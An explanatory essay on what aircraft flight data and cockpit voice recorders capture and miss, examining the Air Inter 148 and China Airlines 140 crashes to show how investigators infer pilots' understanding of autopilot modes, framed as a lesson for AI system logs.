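# Flight recorders and crews' misunderstanding of automation: accident cases and their lessons for AI logs

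## What flight recorders capture and what they leave out

Flight recorders store information that investigators use to reconstruct a flight. A large airliner carries two kinds that can survive a severe crash. The flight data recorder (FDR) stores aircraft measurements, control positions and system states over time, and the cockpit voice recorder (CVR) stores speech, alarms and other cockpit sounds. Investigators can often use these recordings to establish to the second what an aircraft's automation did before an accident, but the recordings are much weaker evidence of how the pilots understood it. Trained crews have misunderstood automation that was working as designed, and in those cases a complete account of what the automation did still didn't explain why the crew misunderstood it.

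Companies that run AI systems keep machine logs, which record a system's inputs, states and actions. Like flight recorders, these logs omit what the operators, the people who supervise or direct the system, believe. Aviation investigators have worked on this problem for decades, with recorders whose contents the law specifies in some detail.

### What each recorder stores

*Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, a US federal regulation published online in the eCFR, lists 91 kinds of measurement. Airliners built after 19 August 2002 must record at least the first 88. These include basic flight data such as time, altitude, airspeed, pitch and roll. The entries more useful for studying automation include the modes of the autopilot and the automatic thrust system, the positions of the cockpit controls and the force the pilots applied to them. The list also includes the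 altitude, speed and rate of descent that the pilots selected, but only for aircraft that already have a source for that information. The recorder must run from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll, and the airline must keep the data from the last 25 hours of operation.

Many aircraft store far more than the minimum. Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Its FDR stored around 1,300 parameters, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French safety investigation authority, but it normally stored the airspeed shown on the left-hand pilot's main display and not the right-hand pilot's.

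The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) rule *CAT.IDE.A.185 Cockpit voice recorder* requires the recorder to capture radio calls, the interphone, the signal from each pilot's microphone and the general sound of the cockpit, all against a timescale. Investigators can work out engine speed from the background noise and hear a stall warning or a lever moving. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) adds that crews' remarks reveal their intentions and their awareness of the aircraft. But if a pilot says nothing about a display, the recording can't show whether the pilot read it correctly or never looked at it.

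Investigators synchronize the two recordings using events that appear on both. For Air France 447, the BEA used the alarms, mainly the stall warning, and matched the recordings to within about a tenth of a second. That precision lets investigators tell whether a remark came before or after a change in the automation, which helps them work out what the speaker was reacting to.

Many of an aircraft's computers also store fault messages for maintenance engineers, in a maintenance memory separate from the crash-protected recorders. These messages can show which sensor or computer had stopped giving valid data, but they were not designed for reconstructing accidents. The A330's flight guidance computers had not recorded accurate times for their messages, so the BEA had to work out the times from the FDR and CVR.

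The other source is the quick access recorder, which airlines use for their own safety work. It stores flight parameters so that staff can easily retrieve them. Guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes it as a source for flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of everyday flights. It usually has no crash protection. When the BEA examined the optical disk from the A330's quick access recorder, the only zone likely to hold flight data yielded one second of information in every hundred, which added nothing to what the investigators already had.

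EASA's guidance also covers an airborne image recorder, which could in principle preserve a picture of the instruments, but even a perfect picture would not show which instrument a pilot was looking at.

### How long a voice recording lasts

A CVR records in a loop, erasing the oldest sound. The first mandatory recorders, in 1966, kept the last 30 minutes. The norm later became two hours, and US and European regulators are now moving to 25 hours on different schedules.

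In the United States, Congress set the main deadlines for 25-hour cockpit voice recorders (CVRs) in 2024, and the FAA issued its own rule in February 2026. *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, an FAA notice to aircraft owners and airlines, gives the requirements as of August 2026. Airliners built on or after 16 May 2025 must have a 25-hour recorder, and existing airliners must have one by 16 May 2030. For other newly built aircraft that must carry a CVR, many of them business jets, the requirement starts in February 2027 or February 2029, depending on weight.

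The European Union requires 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on aeroplanes with a maximum take-off mass above 27,000 kg that received their first individual certificate of airworthiness on or after 1 January 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/2036* (2020) had postponed that date by a year because of the pandemic, but the FAA's 2026 rule still gave the original one. Britain has the same threshold and date, and its minimum for every other aeroplane under the rule is still two hours. A British airline can therefore keep the two-hour recorder in an airliner delivered in 2020, whereas an American airline would have to replace it by May 2030.

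The extra hours matter most after a near miss. A crash usually cuts the power and stops the recorder, so the last two hours survive. After a near miss, the aircraft flies on or sits at the gate with its systems running, and the recorder overwrites the earlier audio. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and passed over two other aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline realized how serious the event was, the recorder had overwritten the audio. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, could identify several safety problems, but according to the FAA it had no direct evidence of the crew's decisions, coordination or perception of their surroundings.

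The same thing happened after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 near Portland, Oregon, in January 2024. The pilots landed fourteen minutes after the emergency began, but as Cookson (2025) recounts, nobody promptly pulled the circuit breaker, so the recorder kept running and overwrote the relevant sound. The NTSB has counted at least 28 events since 2003 in which it lost voice recordings this way.

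### One descent, two rules

When pilots misunderstand the automation, they have usually misread its mode. An autopilot mode is the rule the autopilot is following at a given moment, such as holding an altitude or a rate of descent. The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, sets engine thrust automatically and has its own modes.

Suppose an airliner is flying level at 10,000 feet and a controller clears it down to 6,000. The pilot dials 6,000 into the altitude window, selects a vertical speed mode and sets a descent of 1,000 feet per minute. The autopilot lowers the nose to hold that rate, and the autothrottle reduces thrust to keep the speed at 250 knots. About four minutes later, as the aircraft nears 6,000 feet, the autopilot switches without further input from the pilot to a mode that levels the aircraft off, and then to one that holds the new altitude.

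The pilot could also have reached 6,000 feet using another descent mode, which most airliners have. In this mode, the autothrottle brings the engines to idle and the autopilot holds 250 knots by pitching the nose up or down. The pilot does not choose a rate of descent, so the aircraft descends as fast as idle thrust at that speed allows, which may be 2,000 feet per minute or more. The altitude and speed windows look the same as before, and the nose is down in both cases.

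The pilot tells the two apart by reading the flight mode annunciator, a strip on the main display that shows the active modes as abbreviations. The same display has the flight director, a pair of guidance bars that show the pitch and roll to fly. A pilot can follow the bars by hand when the autopilot is off. The computer calculates this guidance from the active mode, so a pilot who follows the bars accurately in a mode he did not intend will fly the wrong path.

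Pilots manage all this with a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves and what it will do next. Mode confusion occurs when a pilot is wrong about which mode is active or what a mode does. In the example, a pilot might think vertical speed mode is active when the idle descent mode is, or might read the annunciator correctly but mistakenly expect the idle descent mode to limit the rate to 1,000 feet per minute. A clearer display might help with the first mistake but would do little for the second, because the pilot misunderstands how the mode works.

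An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its user did not expect or cannot explain. It often ends a period of mode confusion, but the two can occur separately. A pilot may hold a false belief about the mode for several minutes while nothing happens to contradict it, and a broken sensor can surprise a pilot who understands the modes perfectly. The FDR has no parameter for either condition, so investigators infer them, mostly from actions that make no sense in the active mode but would have made sense in another.

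### Five questions about the same event

If the aircraft in the example flew into a hill at 2,000 feet per minute, investigators would have to establish five things:

1. What did the system do?
2. What did it display?
3. What did the pilot notice?
4. What did the pilot believe?
5. Why did the pilot act that way?

The questions further down the list have less evidence to answer them, and their answers are more vulnerable to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something ended to overestimate how easy it was to foresee.

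Recorded data is most useful for establishing what the system did. The FDR records modes, settings and movements, maintenance memory can add faults, and engineers can feed the recorded inputs into a simulation to see whether a healthy aircraft would have behaved the same way. Hindsight hardly affects the numbers, but it does affect which ones people look at. An analyst who knows that the rate of descent killed everyone will plot that one parameter out of 1,300, and it looks unmistakable on the page. For the crew, it was one reading among many while they were talking to a controller and preparing to land.

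Investigators often have to infer what a given pilot's display showed, either by calculating it or by reproducing it in a simulator. US rules require a record of the display format and the active modes, but that record is not a copy of the screen. In thirteen other cases of unreliable airspeed on Airbus A330s and A340s, the BEA also found that the recorded data did not always include the audible stall warning. It is easy to mistake information that was somewhere in the cockpit for information that the crew had.

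The best evidence of what a pilot noticed is a spoken callout, or a control movement that follows a change too closely to be coincidence. Surviving pilots can also say what they remember seeing. Experimenters can track other pilots' eyes in a simulator to learn roughly how often people miss a certain cue, but this can't establish whether the pilot on the recorded flight missed it. Once investigators know that a cue was important, silence on the CVR starts to seem like inattention. The pilot may have been inattentive, but pilots also leave many things unsaid on flights that end safely.

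A pilot's belief leaves no direct trace unless he states it. Investigators can look for a belief that would make a whole series of his actions reasonable, and a simulator study can show that other pilots become confused in the same way. But several beliefs may fit the same actions, and a confusion that is common in the simulator is only a likely explanation of the accident. Interviews help if the pilot survives, but by then he has learned what the automation was really doing and may sincerely remember a doubt he did not have. Concern about his job or a court case may also influence his account.

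Explaining why a pilot acted requires all of this and evidence from outside the flight, such as training records, written procedures, rosters and the airline's habits. The FAA counts workload, fatigue and distraction among the factors that voice recordings help investigators to examine. Hindsight does the most damage at this stage, because a description of what the pilot should have done can be mistaken for an explanation. "He failed to check the annunciator" compares the flight with a safer one, but leaves out what he was attending to instead and why that seemed good enough. Some of the BEA's summary of Air France 447 has this form, such as the findings that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed with the right procedure and did not diagnose the stall. Those findings may well be correct, but they leave open what the crew thought was happening.

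How closely an inquiry needs to examine a crew's reasoning depends on its purpose. Under *Annex 13* (2024), the accident investigation standard of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, the sole purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Showing that a pilot broke a procedure may be enough to blame him, but to prevent the next accident, investigators need to know why the mistake seemed reasonable at the time, because other crews will have the same display and training. Courts and employers may also want the recordings for their own ends, within legal limits that vary by country, and pilots know this. When the FAA proposed 25-hour recorders, the Teamsters union and several individual commenters objected that crews would talk less freely in the cockpit.

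## Air Inter 148 (1992): the descent mode and what the crew probably believed

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a wooded mountain while descending towards Strasbourg. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board, including both pilots. The autopilot was holding a steady descent of 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the rate the approach called for, very probably because of a selection the pilots had made. A government commission spent 22 months trying to work out why they would have made it. Its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (Ministry of Transport and Tourism, 1993) leaves several explanations open and does not choose between the two most likely.

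Both pilots were new to the A320. The captain had flown 162 of his 8,806 hours on it, and the co-pilot 61 of his 3,615. They had planned to approach on a radio beam that gives both lateral and vertical guidance, then circle to land from the other direction. When the controller warned that three departures would delay them, they switched to an approach in which radio beacons give only bearing and distance, and the crew manages the descent. The controller gave them a series of headings towards it. At 18:19 UTC he cleared them for the final approach, and the aircraft began descending from 5,000 feet about 11 nautical miles from the Strasbourg beacon, as the procedure required.

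### One knob for an angle or a rate

A320 pilots set the autopilot's targets on the flight control unit, a panel below the windscreen. One button on it switches between two pairs of modes. In one pair, the autopilot steers a heading and holds a vertical speed in feet per minute. In the other, it steers a track over the ground and holds a flight path angle in degrees. A pilot flying headings for a controller is therefore also in vertical speed mode, and has to press the button to set a flight path angle.

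Pilots use the same knob and window for whichever vertical mode is active. In 1992, the window showed two digits in both modes, according to the FAA's case history of the accident, *Airbus A320-111*. A descent angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33" because the window showed vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute. Lettering near the number identified the mode, as did the main display.

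The captain had briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The rate that goes with an angle depends on how fast the aircraft is moving over the ground:

descent rate = ground speed × tan(angle)

A 3.3-degree descent requires about 5.8 feet per minute for each knot of ground speed (one knot is about 101 feet per minute, and the tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.0577). At 137 knots that comes to 800 feet per minute, the commission's figure for a normal approach speed. The A320 was flying at about 170 knots, which required about 990 feet per minute. The correct entry in vertical speed mode was therefore between -08 and -10.

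An entry of -33 at 170 knots produces a descent path of nearly 11 degrees. The aircraft loses about 1,160 feet per nautical mile, compared with 350 on the briefed path. Investigators estimated from the damaged trees on the mountain that the aircraft was descending at about 12 degrees when it entered the forest. It struck the slope at 2,620 feet, about a minute after leaving 5,000 feet. Under the published procedure, aircraft were still at 3,660 feet seven miles from the beacon, but this one crashed before reaching that point.

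### What survived the fire

Fire destroyed the flight data recorder. Laboratory tests suggested that the initial intense blaze lasted less than 15 minutes, which the casing could have withstood, but that the fire then burned more slowly for five or six hours and fused the tape to its mechanism. The cockpit voice recorder lay just above it, and its tape was twisted but playable.

The flight data came instead from the unprotected quick access recorder in the avionics bay. Technicians read its torn and stretched tape partly by hand and recovered everything except parts of the last 25 seconds. Ground radars also recorded the aircraft's track, but investigators relied mainly on this tape to reconstruct the descent.

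An intact flight data recorder would not have answered the main question, because both devices stored the same 213 parameters. French rules required only 25. The parameters included some autopilot modes but not which of the two pairs was active, and no target values except those for the engines, so investigators had no recording of the mode or of the number in the window.

No one mentioned them on the voice recording either. The pilots weren't using their headset microphones to talk to each other, so the general cockpit microphone picked up their conversation. Digital filtering didn't make the doubtful words clearer, although a panel of listeners agreed on some of them. No one identified the vertical mode in the intelligible speech.

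### Reconstructing the mode

The commission worked out the mode from the way the aircraft moved. It first checked whether the crew had changed modes late in the approach. When an A320 pilot changes modes, the autopilot adopts the aircraft's heading or descent rate at that instant as its new target. During a turn or at the start of a descent, this produces a visible jolt in the control surfaces. The quick access recorder showed no such jolt from the start of the last turn onwards, so the crew had kept the same pair of modes throughout.

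Engineers then simulated the turn and the start of the descent under each pair of modes. The heading and vertical speed pair matched the recorded data better. In angle mode, they had to select 9.9 degrees, the steepest angle the window could show, to come near the recorded descent rate, and even then the simulated aircraft reached only about 3,050 feet per minute. The autopilot normally holds its target vertical speed to within 50 feet per minute.

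The autopilot's design allowed a further test of which target it was following. When a pilot selects a descent, the autopilot lowers the nose by a limited amount and starts to ease off only when the aircraft is within a certain margin of the target. On this flight the margin was 1,050 feet per minute. The easing should therefore begin at 2,250 feet per minute if the target was 3,300, and at about 1,965 if the target was an angle of 9.9 degrees. The recording shows the elevator movement that marks the start of the easing at about 2,250, which is consistent with a target of 3,300.

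These tests are strong evidence that the autopilot was in vertical speed mode. They also rule out the idle descent mode described in the previous section, since several recorded values were incompatible with it. The commission still had to explain how a crew that had briefed 3.3 degrees came to be in vertical speed mode with that target.

### Explanations that fit the same descent

The explanations that the commission retained imply different things about what the pilots saw and believed.

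| What may have happened | What the window would have shown | What the crew would have believed | Commission's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| They forgot to change mode, or forgot that heading mode brings vertical speed with it | -33 | The aircraft would follow a 3.3-degree path | Quite probable |
| They pressed the wrong button when trying to change mode | -33 | The aircraft would follow a 3.3-degree path | Quite probable |
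| They chose to stay in vertical speed mode but entered the briefed number | -33 | They had the right mode and a suitable value | Quite probable |
| They pressed the right button and it failed | -33 | The aircraft would follow a 3.3-degree path | Not very probable |
| They entered a correct vertical speed and the system corrupted it | About -08 | The aircraft would descend at about 800 feet per minute | Not very probable |

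Several facts support the explanation that the crew meant to change the mode but didn't. Air Inter's simulator course taught pilots to fly this kind of approach using track and angle, so a crew following its training would have expected to set an angle of 3.3 degrees. The controller's headings had put them in heading and vertical speed instead, and they were busy when the time came to change. The recorded data shows the last heading adjustment 20 seconds before the descent, then the flaps, the descent and the landing gear within about ten seconds of one another. The captain had flown only three such approaches during his supervised flights on the A320, and the co-pilot four.

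The commission suggested that the crew might have pressed the wrong button, the one that changes the units of height, which would have had the same effect as forgetting to change mode. This is a reasonable guess at how they could have believed they had changed mode when they had not, but nothing in the recordings distinguishes it from forgetting.

The A320's certification trials are weak evidence against the idea that the two modes were easy to confuse. Observers logged 81 crew errors on 50 test flights and 16 more in 20 simulator sessions, but found no misunderstanding of the flight modes that they could attribute to unfamiliar features of the cockpit. However, the Ministry of Transport and Tourism report adds that the surviving documents could not establish with certainty which modes the crews had used. If pilots seldom used the angle mode, the trials would have had little chance of revealing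 the problem.

The crew may instead have stayed in vertical speed mode on purpose. According to the commission's findings, published in English by the FAA (2022), the aircraft was still about ten degrees to the left of the approach track when it started down, and a pilot who is still correcting towards a track may prefer to keep steering by headings. On this account, the captain knew which mode he was in and dialled "33" because he remembered the number from the briefing. He would then have entered the wrong value rather than confused the modes, although the aircraft would have behaved the same way. But he would have had to ignore the meaning of a familiar quantity, since 3,300 feet per minute is far outside the normal range for an approach.

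The commission could not exclude a system fault. Investigators knew of cases in which the mode button had failed to work. They also knew that, eight months after the accident, a faulty flight control unit had made Air Inter aircraft respond abnormally on three occasions. A similar fault could have turned a selection of 800 feet per minute into 3,300 on the accident flight. However, A320s had flown 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992, and the airlines had identified only one such fault.

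The number itself is also evidence against corruption. Pilots could select descents of up to 6,000 feet per minute in steps of 100, which gives 60 possible values. If a corrupted value were equally likely to be any of them, it would match the digits of the briefed angle about once in 60 times. This figure is only a rough guide, because real faults need not be random. But either a slip by the crew or a failed mode button would explain the match without coincidence.

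The commission ruled out some explanations, including a broken segment in the display window that made 9.3 degrees look like 3.3. It rejected that one because the mode was almost certainly vertical speed, and because 9.3 degrees would have produced a much gentler descent than the recorded one. It could not rule out that the autopilot had started the descent on its own as a pilot turned the knob, since similar faults had occurred, but it judged that this would have contributed little or nothing to the accident. The descent began at the planned distance and about 15 seconds after the clearance, so the crew evidently wanted to descend at that moment.

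### Two extra zeros

After the accident, the display changed so that a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-3300", while an angle of 3.3 degrees still appeared as "-3.3". The change reflects a judgement that the resemblance between the old displays mattered, and the commission agreed. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* records that the commission thought the design of the vertical mode controls could have contributed by making certain errors more likely.

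The new display helps whichever of the more likely explanations is true. A pilot who has forgotten to change mode, pressed the wrong button or pressed one that didn't work will see the value change in hundreds as he turns the knob, and is unlikely to stop at -3300 thinking that he has set 3.3 degrees. A pilot who means to use vertical speed but has the briefed number in mind gets the same warning. The extra zeros would not help if the system corrupted a value after the pilot had entered it correctly, because the window would still look right.

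A clearer window also helps only if a pilot checks it again after selecting the descent. The accident would not have happened if the crew had noticed the steep descent they had selected. A ground proximity warning system might have alerted them, but the A320 didn't have one. French rules didn't require it, and false alarms in early trials had put Air Inter off.

The commission wrote at the start of the Ministry of Transport and Tourism report that doubt should benefit safety, and that some of its recommendations therefore address points it had not been able to validate. This makes sense for an inquiry meant to prevent accidents, since adding two zeros is easy and would have done little harm if the diagnosis was mistaken. But because the commission was willing to act on incomplete proof, the redesign is not evidence that the crew misread the window.

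### From the mode to the belief

The safest inference from the reconstructed mode is that the pilots did not intend to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. They started down in the right place, soon after their clearance, on an approach the captain had briefed at 3.3 degrees. No sensible plan for that approach involved an 11-degree path. The "33" also very likely came from the briefing. Both conclusions come from comparing what the active mode was doing with the only flight path the crew had reason to expect.

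It is harder to say what the crew believed once the descent had begun. By the FAA's account, the captain remarked on the need to watch the descent about 30 seconds after it started, at almost the same moment as the co-pilot said that they were nearly on the approach course. The airbrakes also came out at about that time. Pilots use airbrakes to limit speed, so one of them may have been reacting to the speed gained on the steep path without recognizing its cause. The captain may equally have begun to suspect that something was wrong. About 15 seconds later, an automatic voice called out 200 feet.

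The captain's history suggests that he would have acted if he had understood the descent. Seven weeks earlier, in another A320, he had seen the descent rate build to 5,000 feet per minute as the autopilot approached its selected altitude, and had overridden it. At Strasbourg he left the autopilot engaged. He may have thought the aircraft was on a normal path, or his attention may have been on the approach course. The commission found that both pilots had concentrated on their lateral position and omitted several required callouts. The missing callouts show that the pilots did not follow the procedure for monitoring the descent together, but they do not show what either pilot had read on his own display.

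Better recorders would have narrowed the possible explanations. With a record of the selected value, investigators could have tested the theory that the system corrupted it, and a record of button presses would have shown whether a pilot pressed the wrong button or a button failed. But a pilot who forgets to leave vertical speed mode and a pilot who deliberately stays in it press the same buttons, turn the same knob and see the same "-33". Investigators would have needed a remark about the mode to tell them apart, of the kind the voice recorder captured on China Airlines 140 two years later, or an interview with a surviving pilot, as after Asiana 214.

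## China Airlines 140 (1994): what the voice recording showed the crew knew

China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei, crashed next to the runway at Nagoya, Japan, on the evening of 26 April 1994, killing 264 of the 271 people on board, including both pilots. The pilots had been trying to land with the autopilot in go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from an abandoned landing. The captain named go-around mode aloud twice, 15 seconds apart, whereas the crew of Air Inter 148 left no intelligible remark about their vertical mode. He had clearly noticed the mode, but it is much less certain what he expected it to do.

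The tapes from both recorders survived, and the Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) uses them to match the crew's words to the movements of the controls. The co-pilot was flying. He had 1,624 flying hours, 1,034 of them on the A300-600R. The captain had flown for the Taiwanese air force and then as a co-pilot on Boeing 747s before becoming an A300 captain in December 1992.

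### How the autopilot trimmed against the co-pilot

Two surfaces at the tail control an airliner's pitch. The horizontal stabiliser is a small wing, and on the A300 the whole of it tilts. The pilots or the autopilot adjust its angle, which is called trimming, so that nobody has to keep steady pressure on the control wheel. The elevators are hinged panels along the stabiliser's rear edge that move when a pilot pushes or pulls the wheel. The stabiliser is much larger than the elevators, so moving it one degree affects the aircraft considerably more than moving them one degree.

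A firm push on the control wheel disconnected this aircraft's autopilot in most modes, but not in go-around mode. In that mode, a push of about 20 kilograms gave the pilot control of the elevators, but the autopilot stayed on and kept trimming the stabiliser. If the pilot pushed the nose down, the autopilot trimmed it back up. The two inputs could cancel out for a while, so the aircraft might fly almost normally while the stabiliser moved towards its limit.

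At 11:14:05 UTC, the co-pilot was flying the approach by hand at about 1,070 feet when he triggered the go lever, a switch below the thrust lever knobs. Pilots operate it by moving their fingers in the same direction as when they pull the thrust back. The commission thought he had either caught it by accident while adjusting the thrust or mistaken it for the button that disconnects the autothrottle. Thrust increased, the flight director changed to go-around mode and the aircraft levelled off above the glide path, the descent path to the runway marked by a radio beam. Thirteen seconds later, while the co-pilot was still pushing on the wheel, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots, which also went into go-around mode.

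| Time (UTC) | Stabiliser (nose-up) | Elevators (nose-down) | Aircraft pitch (nose-up) | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:14:18 | 5.3° | 3.5° | 5.3° | One of them engages the autopilots without clearly announcing it |
| 11:14:25 | 6.7° | 5.6° | 4.6° | The captain has just told the co-pilot to push down |
| 11:14:31 | 9.5° | 6.0° | 1.8° | The captain has just told him that he is using go-around mode |
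| 11:14:37 | 12.3° | 8.5° | 3.5° | The co-pilot tries the trim switch shortly before and after, without effect |
| 11:14:49 | 12.3° | 9.9° | 5.5° | The co-pilot disconnects the autopilots, then says he still cannot push the nose down |
| 11:14:57 | 12.3° | 9.9° | 8.6° | A second later, the captain says "I, that land mode?" |
| 11:15:03 | 12.3° | 14.1° | 10.6° | The captain takes over |
| 11:15:11 | 12.3° | 14.1° | 21.5° | The captain calls "GO lever" and adds thrust |
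| 11:15:25 | 8.1° | 11.7° | 52.2° | The stall warning sounds |

The stabiliser was close to its nose-up limit within about 18 seconds of the autopilots coming on. For much of that time the aircraft's pitch fell because the co-pilot was pushing the wheel and reducing the thrust. By 11:14:37 the aircraft was descending at about 1,000 feet per minute. The flight path therefore gave the crew little sign of the stabiliser's movement.

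As the speed dropped, the nose began to rise again. At 11:14:57 the wings met the air at too steep an angle, and the automatic stall protection applied maximum thrust. With the stabiliser so far out of trim, the thrust pitched the nose up sharply. The captain took over, pushed the wheel fully forward and briefly cut the thrust. He then apparently gave up the landing and added thrust to climb away. The aircraft pitched up beyond 52 degrees, stalled and fell from about 1,730 feet.

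### Turning the recording into evidence

People have to agree on what a voice recording contains before they can analyse it. In the United States, the NTSB forms a group to write the transcript before the analysis begins, according to the trade publisher Informa Markets. This order makes it less likely that a theory about the accident will influence how the group transcribes an unclear word. The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019) has a separate section on sound spectrum studies, in which specialists identify noises by their frequencies. At Nagoya, investigators recognized the sounds of the co-pilot's trim switch and of the flap lever passing through its gates.

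The pilots always used the intercom, so the channels for both seats recorded the same speech and investigators couldn't tell from them who had sat where. They worked it out from the pilots' replies about their shoulder harnesses and from the positions of the wrecked seats, since the co-pilot was about 16 centimetres taller than the captain.

Translation adds more uncertainty. The commission warns that only the Japanese version of its report is authentic, so English readers may be two translations away from what the crew of this Taiwanese airline said. This matters little for a term such as "GO lever" but more for small words. At 11:14:16 the captain said something translated in the English version as "That", and the co-pilot acknowledged it. Two seconds later the autopilots came on. The commission could not determine whether the captain was ordering the co-pilot to engage them, repeating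 an earlier order to disengage something, or giving no order at all.

Investigators can also study how people spoke. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, has published a method based on conversation analysis, which examines features such as pauses, overlaps and points where another speaker could have come in. A plain transcript doesn't distinguish a hesitant "yes" from a prompt one. A higher voice or faster speech may also be a sign of stress, but it doesn't show what caused it. Late in the flight, the captain shouted that the aircraft would stall if this went on. The commission interpreted this as shock at either the steep climb or the co-pilot's flap setting. Outsiders often can't check judgements about tone because investigators may release only a transcript, as the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* explains for the United States.

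Callouts are easier to interpret. At 11:15:02 the co-pilot reported that the throttle had "latched", which is good evidence that he had read this on the annunciator. A missing callout, as at Strasbourg, is much weaker evidence that a pilot hadn't noticed something. At 11:14:17 the aircraft was so far above the glide path that the manual required the captain to make a callout, and he didn't. But six seconds later he told the co-pilot to push down, so he had evidently seen that they were too high.

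The co-pilot's silence is even harder to interpret. He must have felt that the control wheel was unusually heavy, but he pushed on it for half a minute before mentioning it at 11:14:51. The commission suggested that he was under too much stress to report it properly. He had triggered the lever by mistake, and the captain was giving him one instruction after another. The crew of Air France 447 likewise never mentioned a stall warning that is clear on the recording.

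A gap in a transcript does not always mean the pilots were silent. A radio transmission covered anything the pilots said just before the autopilots disengaged at 11:14:49, so investigators could not tell whether the captain had ordered them turned off.

### Knowing the mode's name

The voice recording is strong evidence that the captain knew go-around mode was active. Five seconds after the co-pilot triggered the go-around lever, the captain told him that he had triggered it, and the captain named the mode at 11:14:30 and 11:14:45. The captain also seems to have wanted to cancel the mode. At 11:14:12 he said "disengage it", and the commission thought he most likely meant the mode, although he could have meant the autothrottle.

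Neither pilot managed to cancel go-around mode. Pressing the button for land mode, in which the autopilot follows the radio beam to the runway, did not cancel it, because a pilot first had to select other modes for both lateral and vertical control. The commission inferred that the crew had used only the land mode button. If so, they knew which mode was engaged but did not know how to leave it.

It is harder to show that the crew also misunderstood what go-around mode would do when they pushed the control wheel against it. The best evidence is the order to push down at 11:14:23. The commission's timeline contains no order to stop pushing after the captain noticed at 11:14:30 that the mode was still active. A pilot who knew that the autopilot was trimming against the push would have wanted to disconnect the autopilot immediately, and each control wheel had a button for that.

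But this argument assumes that the captain knew the autopilots were on. The co-pilot had switched them off at 11:11:36 to fly by hand, and the commission could not establish who switched them back on. If the captain thought the co-pilot was still flying by hand, he would have expected go-around mode to affect only the flight director's guidance, and pushing the nose down would have been a sensible order. He might have understood the mode but been mistaken about whether the autopilots were on.

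The commission considered two other possibilities. The captain may have known that the autopilots were on but assumed that the co-pilot had cancelled go-around mode when told to. This explanation fits the captain's order to push at 11:14:23, which came after the first "disengage it" and before he noticed that the mode was still on. It fits less well after 11:14:30, when he knew that the first attempt had failed.

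The captain may instead have believed that a pilot could safely overpower the autopilot. The commission thought he could have formed this belief on the Boeing 747. He could also have got it from the A300, which in land mode allowed pilots to help the autopilot capture the glide path by pushing or pulling on the wheel. If this explanation is right, it is the clearest case of knowing a mode's name without understanding its effects. I would not treat it as established, because the recording doesn't show that the captain knew the autopilots were on.

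In *The A300 Crash in Nagoya*, the German computer science group RVS interprets the captain's words differently, as repeated orders to disconnect the autopilot that the co-pilot failed to carry out for about 40 seconds. The first "disengage it" cannot have meant the autopilot, because the captain said it six seconds before either autopilot was on. When he said "disengage again" at about 11:14:30, he had just mentioned go-around mode, so he probably meant the mode then too. But the pronouns leave some doubt, and RVS says that the question of why the co-pilot didn't disconnect the autopilot "probably cannot be answered".

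The recording reveals less about what the co-pilot knew, because he mostly just acknowledged what the captain told him. When the captain said for the second time that they were in go-around mode, he answered "Yes, sir", so he heard the remark but may not have understood it. He also pressed the trim switch three times between 11:14:20 and 11:14:39, although it does nothing while the autopilot is on. He may not have known that the autopilot was on, or he may have acted instinctively because the wheel was heavy. He knew by 11:14:49, when he announced that he had disengaged it. He may not have realized that the autopilot was working against him during much of the struggle, which the Los Angeles Times' *Computer System Precipitated Japan Jet Crash, Probe Finds* described as a "terrifying battle" between the co-pilot and the computer.

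The co-pilot's training records don't settle the matter. In late 1992, a simulator instructor ticked an item about misuse of the autopilot in go-around mode, which Airbus said was a response to a 1991 incident in Moscow. The commission could not find out what the co-pilot had practised. The captain's course checklist did not include the item.

Knowing the mode was little help to the crew once the co-pilot had disconnected the autopilots, because the stabiliser stayed where the autopilots had left it. Neither pilot mentioned the stabiliser. After taking over, the captain asked, "What's the matter with this?", which could have meant the heavy wheel, the rising nose or the thrust. His use of the trim switch is better evidence that he didn't know the stabiliser was near its nose-up limit. He pressed the switch only intermittently and brought the stabiliser back by just 1.4 degrees in about eight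 seconds. A pilot who knew its position would have had good reason to hold the switch down.

### Whether a push should disconnect the autopilot

Three earlier crews had lost control of their trim in a similar way, in an A300-600 in March 1985, an older A300 at Helsinki in January 1989 and an Airbus A310 at Moscow in February 1991. The 1985 incident began with a change to altitude hold mode, and the other two began with a change to go-around mode. Each time, the crew's inputs on the control wheel conflicted with the automatic system, the stabiliser went far out of trim, and the crew had to deal with the aircraft's rapidly changing attitude before they could understand the situation.

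After the 1985 incident, Airbus developed a modification that disconnected the autopilot if a pilot pushed or pulled the control wheel with more than 15 kilograms of force. The modification did not apply in go-around mode or in the last 400 feet of an automatic landing. The Nagoya aircraft had this modification. In June 1993, Airbus offered a further change that extended the disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet, but classed it as "Recommended", so airlines could decide when to install it.

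China Airlines did not consider the change urgent and planned to make it whenever a flight control computer needed repair. The airline had sent eight of these computers for repair in 1992, but it sent none between June 1993 and the accident, so the Nagoya aircraft still had the old design. The commission partly blamed Airbus, which had not clearly explained the technical background to the change or the seriousness of the earlier incidents.

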